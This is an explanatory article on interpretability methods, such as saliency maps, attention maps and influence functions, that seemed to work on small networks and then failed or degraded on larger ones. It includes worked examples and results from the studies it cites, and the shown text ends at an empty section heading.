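# Interpretability and robustness methods that failed to transfer from small or toy settings

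## What counts as a failure to transfer from a small setting to a large one?

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on instructions that a person wrote, so its developers can know that it works without knowing how. Interpretability research develops methods for explaining what happens inside a network. Robustness research tries to harden networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the network misclassifies them. In both fields, researchers usually test a new method first in a small setting, meaning a small network, a simple dataset or a toy model built for the purpose. Some of the best-known methods looked sound there but later gave wrong or incomplete answers on larger networks or richer data. The phrase "failure to transfer" covers quite different events of this kind, including some in which size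 played no part.

### How a network computes

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. In a very common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. This output is the neuron's activation. The activations of a layer form a vector, so the state of a layer with 100 neurons is a point in a 100-dimensional space. A direction in that space corresponds to a particular mixture of neurons. Adding neurons to a layer makes the network wider, and adding layers makes it deeper. The last layer of a classifier outputs one score for each possible answer.

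The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, and nobody chooses their values. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers of a language model start from random values and give the model a simple task, predicting the next word of a text. After each of trillions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Researchers can read and overwrite every parameter and activation in the finished model, but they lack an account of what all these numbers do.

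The nudging relies on gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that enters a calculation, and each slope is the rate at which the result changes when that number alone moves a little. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a function with only two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the weights are 3 and −1, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, −1), the same as the weights. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to find which way to move each one, while many explanation methods use gradients with respect to the input to find which pixels the output is sensitive to. The slopes in this two-weight function are the same everywhere, but in a deep network they change from point to point, so a prediction based on them can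 be badly wrong a short distance away.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and usually a block of ordinary neurons. Both add their output to the token's vector, and after the last layer the model turns that vector into a score for every token that could come next.

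### The usual small and large settings

The standard small dataset in image research is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MNIST* gives its size as 70,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, including 60,000 for training. Each image is a list of only 784 numbers, most of which represent pixels close to pure black or pure white. CIFAR-10 has slightly larger images, in colour. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly among ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Each image has 3,072 numbers because each pixel has three colour values. The usual large setting is ImageNet, whose most widely used subset has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes.

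In language research, "small setting" usually means a small model rather than a small dataset. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, note that the founding work on transformer circuits (sets of components that together carry out an identifiable task) studied two-layer transformers that had attention heads and no other neurons. A well-known later analysis used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads across 80 layers. Moonshot AI's more recent *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24,000 times as many as the small GPT-2. "Large" is therefore relative. A model with two or eight billion parameters is a demanding test for a method first developed on a single layer, but it is still tiny compared with the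 models that companies deploy.

Constructed toy models are smaller still, and some contain no trained network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. Each direction stands for a feature, a property of the input that a network might represent. Because the experimenters knew the true directions, they could compare them with whatever a method recovered.

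One of the main attractions of starting small is that researchers know a toy model's true features before the experiment begins, which nobody does for a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes networks whose weights researchers wrote by hand or produced by compiling a simple program, so that a correct explanation is available in advance.

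Researchers also use small settings because they require less computation. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing, and their exact form requires a table with an entry for every pair of model parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) point out in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the method's early success on a deep network involved one with 2,600 parameters. The table for that network has fewer than seven million entries, while the table for a model of Chinchilla's size would have about 5 × 10²¹. Small experiments are also easy to repeat. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) uses hundreds of models trained on artificial tasks, enough to distinguish a regular pattern from an accident of one training run.

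Sharkey and colleagues compare well-studied small networks to the fruit flies and mice of biology, on which researchers can check one another's results. They also warn that a field that concentrates on toy models may reward methods that do not generalise to the systems people are worried about. Large networks differ from small ones in more than size. Single attention heads tend to matter less in larger models, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds that the ways in which layers can combine become much harder to analyse. Some behaviour is also absent from smaller models. When Lieberum and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by the letter of the answer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26% right, about the same as guessing among four letters, and the 70-billion version got 68%.

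### What transfer means and how to measure it

A method transfers if it keeps its claimed property when researchers apply it to a larger model or richer data. Running without error on the larger model is not enough. Judging transfer requires stating the property first, and the property differs between methods. For a defence, it might be accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. For an influence function, it is agreement with the actual effect of deleting the training example and retraining.

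Agreement of that sort is often a matter of order. Someone looking for the training images behind a mistake wants the most important ones at the top of the list and cares less about the exact size of each effect. Spearman rank correlation measures how well two orderings match. It runs from 1 (the same order) through values near 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). To compute it, rank the items on each measure, take the difference d between the two ranks of every item, and put the squared differences into the formula

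ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and no two items tie. Here are five invented training images, with the effect that a formula predicts for deleting each one and the effect measured by retraining:

| Image | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Predicted rank | Measured rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
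| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The formula swaps two pairs of neighbours and otherwise gets the order right, even though it predicts an effect for image A three times too large. Suppose instead that retraining had put C first and A third and left the others where the formula placed them. The sum would be 8 and ρ would fall to 0.6. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 can therefore mean that the formula put the wrong item at the top of the list.

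A good score also means little until one knows what a useless method would score. To find out, researchers use randomised baselines. They run the same method on a network with random weights, or replace learned directions with random ones, and check whether it still appears to succeed. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests for saliency maps, which are pictures marking the parts of an input that are said to have mattered to the output. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones. The other trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both tests. In the two-weight function, for example, replacing the weights 3 and −1 with random weights of 0.5 and 2 changes the gradient from (3, −1) to (0.5, 2). An edge detector uses neither the weights nor the training data, so its drawing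 of the edges in an image would be the same in both tests.

An interpretability method fails a baseline test if it scores similarly on trained and random networks, but this does not prove that it finds nothing in the trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a network with random weights still transforms its inputs and may preserve simple structure that was already in the text. A method applied to the random network might be describing that structure correctly. Still, when the scores are similar, the score on the trained network is not evidence that the method has found something learned.

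### Four kinds of failure

Some methods disappoint on large networks because of a *weak check* rather than because of size, meaning that the original test could not have shown whether the method worked. For example, Guided Backpropagation, a technique for drawing saliency maps, produces convincing pictures, but Adebayo and colleagues got almost the same pictures after randomising the weights, both in small networks trained on MNIST and in a large one trained on ImageNet.

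With a *small-setting artefact*, the method does work in the small setting, but it relies on a peculiarity that larger settings lack. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found that the leading defence of the time did not do much better on the digits than rounding every pixel to black or white, which depends on the pixels already being nearly black or white.

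In a *degrading approximation*, a formula that is accurate in small networks gradually becomes less accurate as networks get deeper or wider. When Basu and colleagues widened a small network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer, the rank correlation between estimated and measured influence fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

In the mildest outcome, a *partial explanation*, the method still runs on the large model but accounts for only part of the behaviour. Lieberum and colleagues described how certain attention heads in Chinchilla pick out the correct answer when the options are labelled A to D, but the description covered only part of what the same heads did when the labels were random letters.

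These categories overlap, so one method can fall under two of them. For example, an approximation may get worse with depth, and the test that first supported it may also have been too easy. The most important distinction is between a weak check and the other categories, because it affects what to blame for the failure. If a method never worked, a better test on the small network could have shown this with fewer resources than an earlier trial on a bigger network.

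To show that a method failed to transfer, someone has to apply the same test in a small setting and a large one and find that the method passes in the first and fails in the second. A failure on a large network is not enough, because the method may never have worked on a small one. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Critics have mostly faulted them for results on real language models, so one could easily assume that they work in small settings. But when Korznikov and colleagues tried four designs on their artificial data, with every feature equally common, three of the four recovered almost none of the 3,200 known features. Earlier constructed tests had typically used dictionaries with about two entries per dimension, while this one used 32, so the older small setting was easier than the problem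 it was meant to represent.

The test used to compare the two settings may also fail to transfer. Heap and colleagues found that automatic scores for the quality of explanations separated trained from random networks fairly well at 70 million parameters, but that the gap narrowed at 6.9 billion. Basu and colleagues had a similar problem on ImageNet, where even the effects measured by retraining were too noisy to be a firm standard for judging the estimates. A poor result at scale can therefore come from the method, the test or both.

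Measuring the property at several sizes helps, since a trend is harder to misread than two isolated results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for models built to be interpretable from the start. It fits curves to small models across a thousandfold range of computing power, extends them to an 8-billion-parameter model, and compares the prediction with the result.

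## Why did saliency maps that looked right fail randomisation tests?

Saliency maps, which give each pixel of an image a number, are the best-documented case of a weak check. Researchers proposed many ways to compute the numbers and often chose among them by how convincing the maps looked. Some of the methods with the best-looking maps later failed the randomisation tests on both small and large networks.

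### How the main methods draw a map

All of these methods start from S(x), the score that the network gives to one class for an image x. The simplest map is the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Gradient maps tend to look like speckled noise, and several later methods are meant to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so a black pixel with value zero always scores zero.

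Integrated gradients addresses saturation. Suppose that a score rises with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat, so S = min(x, 1), and that the pixel's value is 2. The gradient there is 0, although the pixel is the only reason that the score is 1 and not 0. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, and averages the slopes along the straight path from the baseline to the real image:

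E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.5, so the map gives the pixel 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the score. The numbers in such a map always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness.

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation. The ordinary calculation works backwards from the output to the pixels. At each ReLU (a neuron that outputs zero when its summed input is negative), it passes a value back only if the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation also discards negative values. Suppose a pixel feeds two active ReLUs with a weight of 1 each, and the class score is 3a − 5b, where a and b are the neurons' outputs. The true gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, so brightening the pixel lowers the score. Guided backpropagation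 drops the −5 and gives the pixel a value of +3.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter k produces a grid of activations Aᵏ. Grad-CAM takes the last layer of such grids, weights each grid by the average gradient αₖ of the class score with respect to its entries, adds the grids up and sets negative totals to zero:

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

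Grad-CAM produces a soft blob over part of the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this blob by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

Ordinary image data contain no correct map to compare a saliency map with. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single prediction has to determine an unknown score for every input feature, so infinitely many maps fit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) notes that guided backpropagation produces more attractive maps than the plain gradient, but there is no clear sense in which they are better.

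### What the randomisation tests found

Adebayo and colleagues ran their weight test on three kinds of network. Two were small, one fully connected and one convolutional. They trained these on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The third was Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

They randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and worked down towards the pixels, computing a new map after each step, until no trained weights remained. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to show which layers a map depends on. They compared the new maps with the originals by Spearman rank correlation, once with the plus and minus signs and once without, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which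 scores how alike two images look.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same even when all the weights were random, on every dataset and architecture tested. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how similarity was measured. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the maps still resembled the originals by measures that ignore sign. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Someone looking only at the bright outline would not notice that the map no longer separated evidence for the class from evidence against it.

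Adebayo and colleagues ran the shuffled-label test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The networks reached over 95% accuracy on the shuffled training labels but stayed at chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. Integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape, though many attributions had changed sign. An analyst could easily have mistaken that map for a legitimate explanation.

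Integrated gradients keeps the input's shape after randomisation because its formula multiplies the gradients by the image. If the gradients are noise, the product is a speckled copy of the input, and on MNIST the black background stays black. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by leaving out the multiplication. On an Inception network, the maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the originals was about half that of the standard version.

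### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector. The maps that most resembled it came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps had barely changed under randomisation. Edges can appear in a map without any learning. One example is a very small network that slides a single 3 by 3 pixel filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby positions are active. This pattern is the same throughout an area of uniform colour, so the gradient there is constant, but it changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map.

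Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved a stronger result for guided backpropagation. In a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the map is approximately the input image. Their argument goes through the image one small patch at a time:

1. A random filter is active on a patch only if it overlaps positively with it.
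2. Guided backpropagation keeps an active filter only if its weight towards the class score is positive.
3. The map at that patch is therefore a sum of random filters that all overlap positively with the patch. Their other components cancel out on average, and what remains is the patch itself.
4. Adding up the patches restores the image.

The plain gradient skips step 2, so positive and negative weights cancel the shared component as well, leaving noise. The class the user asks about doesn't affect any of this.

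Training changes the map somewhat. Trained filters in the early layers respond to edges, so smooth background drops out and a clean outline remains. But the outline is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

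Network size had little to do with the failure. The theory predicts that extra depth will barely matter, and Nie and colleagues saw essentially the same behaviour in a random three-layer network with pooling as in a random VGG-16. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) mentions earlier work in which guided backpropagation gave wrong explanations even for linear models when the input contained noise. Randomising the weights of a digit classifier could have revealed the problem. Researchers usually checked whether the object was visible in the map, and a method that copies the image always passes that check.

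### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a randomisation test. An MNIST image contains one object on an empty background. A random network may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network should highlight it too, so similar maps don't show that the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. They also paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, so that only one picture in each pair determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in all of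 these tasks, and when an image contained several objects, both highlighted the one relevant to the label.

Their evidence is example maps compared by eye, but it is consistent with what Nie and colleagues found about training. The trained filters determine which patches remain, so a guided backpropagation map does carry information about what the convolutional layers respond to. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps similarly, as the input information a network uses rather than as importance scores. This claim is more modest than the one that made the maps popular, because it does not explain why the network chose one class over another. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they doubt that the randomisation test is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

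Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero if the maps are unrelated noise. A method that produced only noise would therefore get an almost perfect score, and the plain gradient scores better because it is noisy. They add that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the cascade. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map will leave the lake blank whatever the layers above do. Regions with large activations are likely to keep dominating the output. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, the new class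 scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

These arguments explain why a good map might change slowly, but not why guided backpropagation still produces the same map when every layer is random. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who showed that the method passes the test if one compares signed maps.

Binder and colleagues also tested maps by blurring the 30 regions each ranked highest, one after another, and measuring how fast the network's score for the class fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, the score fell faster for guided backpropagation than for the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This is evidence in its favour, but perhaps not evidence that it explains a particular network, since blurring the outlines of the main object would probably hurt most classifiers. Binder and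 colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect the map at all.

The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three systems that locate objects in photographs. Both methods did well on EfficientDet-D0. This system has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. On an older system, Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps filled with a checkerboard pattern and scored far worse than those from integrated gradients.

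Researchers still use the weight test, and they have extended randomised baselines to sparse autoencoders. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies the test to VGG-16 as one of several diagnostics and cites its known shortcomings. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that its maps break down, as they should, when the weights are random. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents an image transformer with a built-in explanation map, again shows that maps can look alike but rank image patches differently. After complete randomisation, the new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old ones (1 means identical up to scale), which on its own would suggest that the maps were almost independent of the weights. But the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109,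 against 0.10 expected by chance.

### Do the maps help anyone find a fault?

A method can pass both randomisation tests and still be of no practical use, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes. One common use of these methods is to catch a network that relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built networks with this fault by adding a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images that it had assigned to other classes moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class. In the comparison networks without the fault, adding the cue moved less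 than 10%.

On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's maps resembled the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. Their structural similarity to it was 0.65 to 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation, the highest score. But the maps of sound networks also highlighted the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the gradient scored higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the tag. No method dealt reliably with the blurred background, and maps of untagged images did not clearly show reliance on a tag.

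The same researchers asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a network for use. Only some knew which cues to look for. No explanation method led participants without that knowledge to reject the faulty networks conclusively. Among those who knew the cues, only TCAV did, a method that measures how far a prediction depends on a concept the user names. SmoothGrad users rated the faulty networks 3 out of 5 whether or not they knew the cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing from a different measure that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues.

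Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that completeness, the property meant to make integrated gradients trustworthy, is part of the problem. If a model S has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness forces the input's score to be S(1) − S(0), whatever happens in between. The score is 1 if S = x, and it is also 1 for a second model whose output climbs from 0 to 2 by the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Raising the input a little further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. A user could see this difference from the gradients, 1 and −2, but not from the scores, which are identical.

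The general theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, where "linear" means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualifies, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. Suppose that someone uses the scores to decide whether a model has some local behaviour, such as rising with a given input. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no", each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

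specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and tossing a coin does equally well. It applies to any class of models rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary ReLU networks are.

Because the theorem concerns the worst case, trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with ten networks each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five methods performed at about chance. The image test was on single pixels, which is stricter than the way people usually read a map. For a reliable answer, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary.

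Most of these methods describe a linear model correctly, so the setting does matter in one respect. But the problems begin with models much smaller than a digit classifier. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and finds that scoring groups of inputs together can avoid the problem.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared sizes directly. They applied five methods to 11 networks with between 7 million and 303 million parameters, on images where a mask marks the diseased area or the animal. One of their measures takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and counts the share that fall inside it. A map of random noise would score about the same as the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The results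 for integrated gradients are not far above that level:

| Images | Share of image inside the mask | Score of integrated gradients across the 11 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID | 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

On the pet images, a network with 11 million parameters scored 0.347, one with 43 million scored 0.348 and the largest scored 0.328. A low score does not prove that a map is wrong, because the network may be using something outside the mask. Still, there is no sign that the maps work in small networks and deteriorate in large ones.

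### Attention maps and saliency maps for text

Explanations of language models often show attention weights as lines between words. For each token, an attention head gives a weight to every token it can draw on, then mixes their information in proportion to those weights. A thick line from "Labradoodle" to "dog" suggests that the model has connected the breed with the animal. Researchers have argued about this reading since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter answered with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

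Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, wanted to use attention maps to study how models represent categories, and first tested the assumptions behind this method. One assumption is that the vector at each position still represents the word that started there. They found that each vector soon became a mixture of several positions as it passed through the layers. By the middle layers, its similarity to the original word's vector had dropped substantially, so a line between two positions in a late layer's map does not necessarily connect two words. They also found that the maps still looked linguistically plausible when they shuffled the word vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention calculation.

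As with guided backpropagation, the map still looks convincing after the thing it is supposed to show is gone. The evidence is thinner, though, because Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for the attention experiments and do not compare models of different sizes. The mixing builds up over the layers, so attention maps may be easier to read in a very shallow transformer. If so, depth would explain part of this failure.

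Gradient-based maps of text have done better on the weight test. Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a BERT model they had fine-tuned to classify sentences as positive or negative. The scores changed as soon as they randomised the top layer, whether or not they multiplied by the input, the step that preserves an object's outline in image maps. The method sums the scores along each word's vector to get one number per word. Positive and negative terms largely cancel in that sum, so little of the input's pattern remains to make a random network's map look right.

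## Why do influence functions match retraining in small networks and not in deep ones?

Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, and researchers can check an estimate by retraining without that example. The estimates matched retraining well in one very small network but much less well in deeper ones, which makes this the clearest case of an approximation that degrades outside small settings. Researchers still disagree about how much of the mismatch comes from the formula and how much from retraining.

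### The formula

Retraining once for every example is far too slow for most datasets. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on example z. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ). Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum the slopes must again be zero:

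∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and Δ is how far the minimum has moved. A first-order expansion replaces each slope at the new point with the slope at the old point plus its rate of change times Δ. The slope of R at θ̂ is zero, because θ̂ was the old minimum. Ignoring the product of the two small quantities ε and Δ leaves

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

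H is the Hessian, the table with an entry for every pair of parameters. It contains the second derivatives of R, which measure curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, amounts to dividing by the curvature. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The estimated change in the loss on a test example is then

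(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where the raised T turns the first gradient into a row, so that the product is a single number.

The simplest model is one number θ, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. At that θ, the loss for z = 10 has slope 4 − 10 = −6 and curvature 1. The influence function formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will shift the mean by −6/5 = −1.2. The mean of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all five examples, but removing the 10 removes a fifth of that curvature. Dividing −1.2 by the remaining 0.8 gives the true shift of −1.5.

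With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true shift, which is 80% for five numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. In larger datasets each example has less weight, so removing one changes the model less and the expansion is more accurate.

Influence functions can be relied on to match retraining when the loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Wherever retraining starts, it ends at the same place, close to the old minimum. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and retraining may end in a different one. The loss is also almost flat in some directions, and because influence functions divide by the curvature, they predict an enormous shift in the parameters there. In other directions the loss curves downwards, so the trained network is not at a minimum. Researchers therefore usually add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which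 is called damping.

### From 2,600 parameters to ImageNet

Koh and Liang began with a convex case, logistic regression, which is a classifier without hidden layers. On MNIST, the predicted changes closely matched retraining for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. It violated the assumptions, since training had not reached a minimum and the loss curved downwards in some directions. For a misclassified digit, they removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.86. (Pearson correlation measures how close pairs of values come to lying on a straight line.)

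"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compared its estimates with retraining on only one network with hidden layers. Its applications all used convex models. One traced a hospital model's errors on children to the four children in its training data. Another used a large ImageNet network with every layer frozen except the last.

Basu and colleagues applied the same procedure to different networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, using networks small enough to compute the inverse exactly. The rank correlation between estimated influence and the effect of retraining fell as they added layers or widened the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they chose the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. For each of the 40, they retrained without that image, starting from the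 trained weights. The table gives the Spearman correlations with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The small CNN is Koh and Liang's design, and the networks listed below it are larger.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
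| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The usual evidence for the decline is the first column, which falls from 0.87 to 0.22. Basu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters on two ImageNet images, and both the Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15.

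The other columns are harder to explain by size. With weight decay, every network tested on both datasets scored higher on CIFAR-10, even though it is the richer dataset. Basu and colleagues suggest that the networks are less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10, meaning they have less spare capacity. The effect of weight decay is also inconsistent. Removing it made the estimates for the small CNN much worse but raised ResNet-18's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.69.

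Each score in the table also comes from a single test image, and scores vary widely between images. Even for the small CNN with weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. The match was also poor for training images at the 30th percentile of estimated influence. Koh and Liang had tested only the images with the highest estimated influence, where the estimates are best. Still, the gap between small and large networks remains when more test images are used. Over eight test images, the correlation was 0.78 for the small CNN on MNIST, and in a similar test it was 0.11 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

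Basu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to curvature. In networks trained on Iris, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and so did the gap between predicted and actual parameter changes. Influence functions rely on a straight-line extrapolation, which becomes inaccurate sooner when slopes change quickly.

Approximate inversion may also contribute to the mismatch. The full Hessian of a large network is too big to invert, so a common method, LiSSA, builds up the result by repeated multiplication. For one parameter with a curvature of 0.5, it adds 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. If the curvature is 0.01, each term is only 1% smaller than the last, and stopping early leaves a large error. On Iris, where Basu and colleagues could compare LiSSA with the exact inverse, it lowered the correlations with retraining only slightly, though more in deeper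 networks.

Finally, the measured effects may be noise. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily mask the effect of deleting one image out of more than a million.

### Is retraining the right standard?

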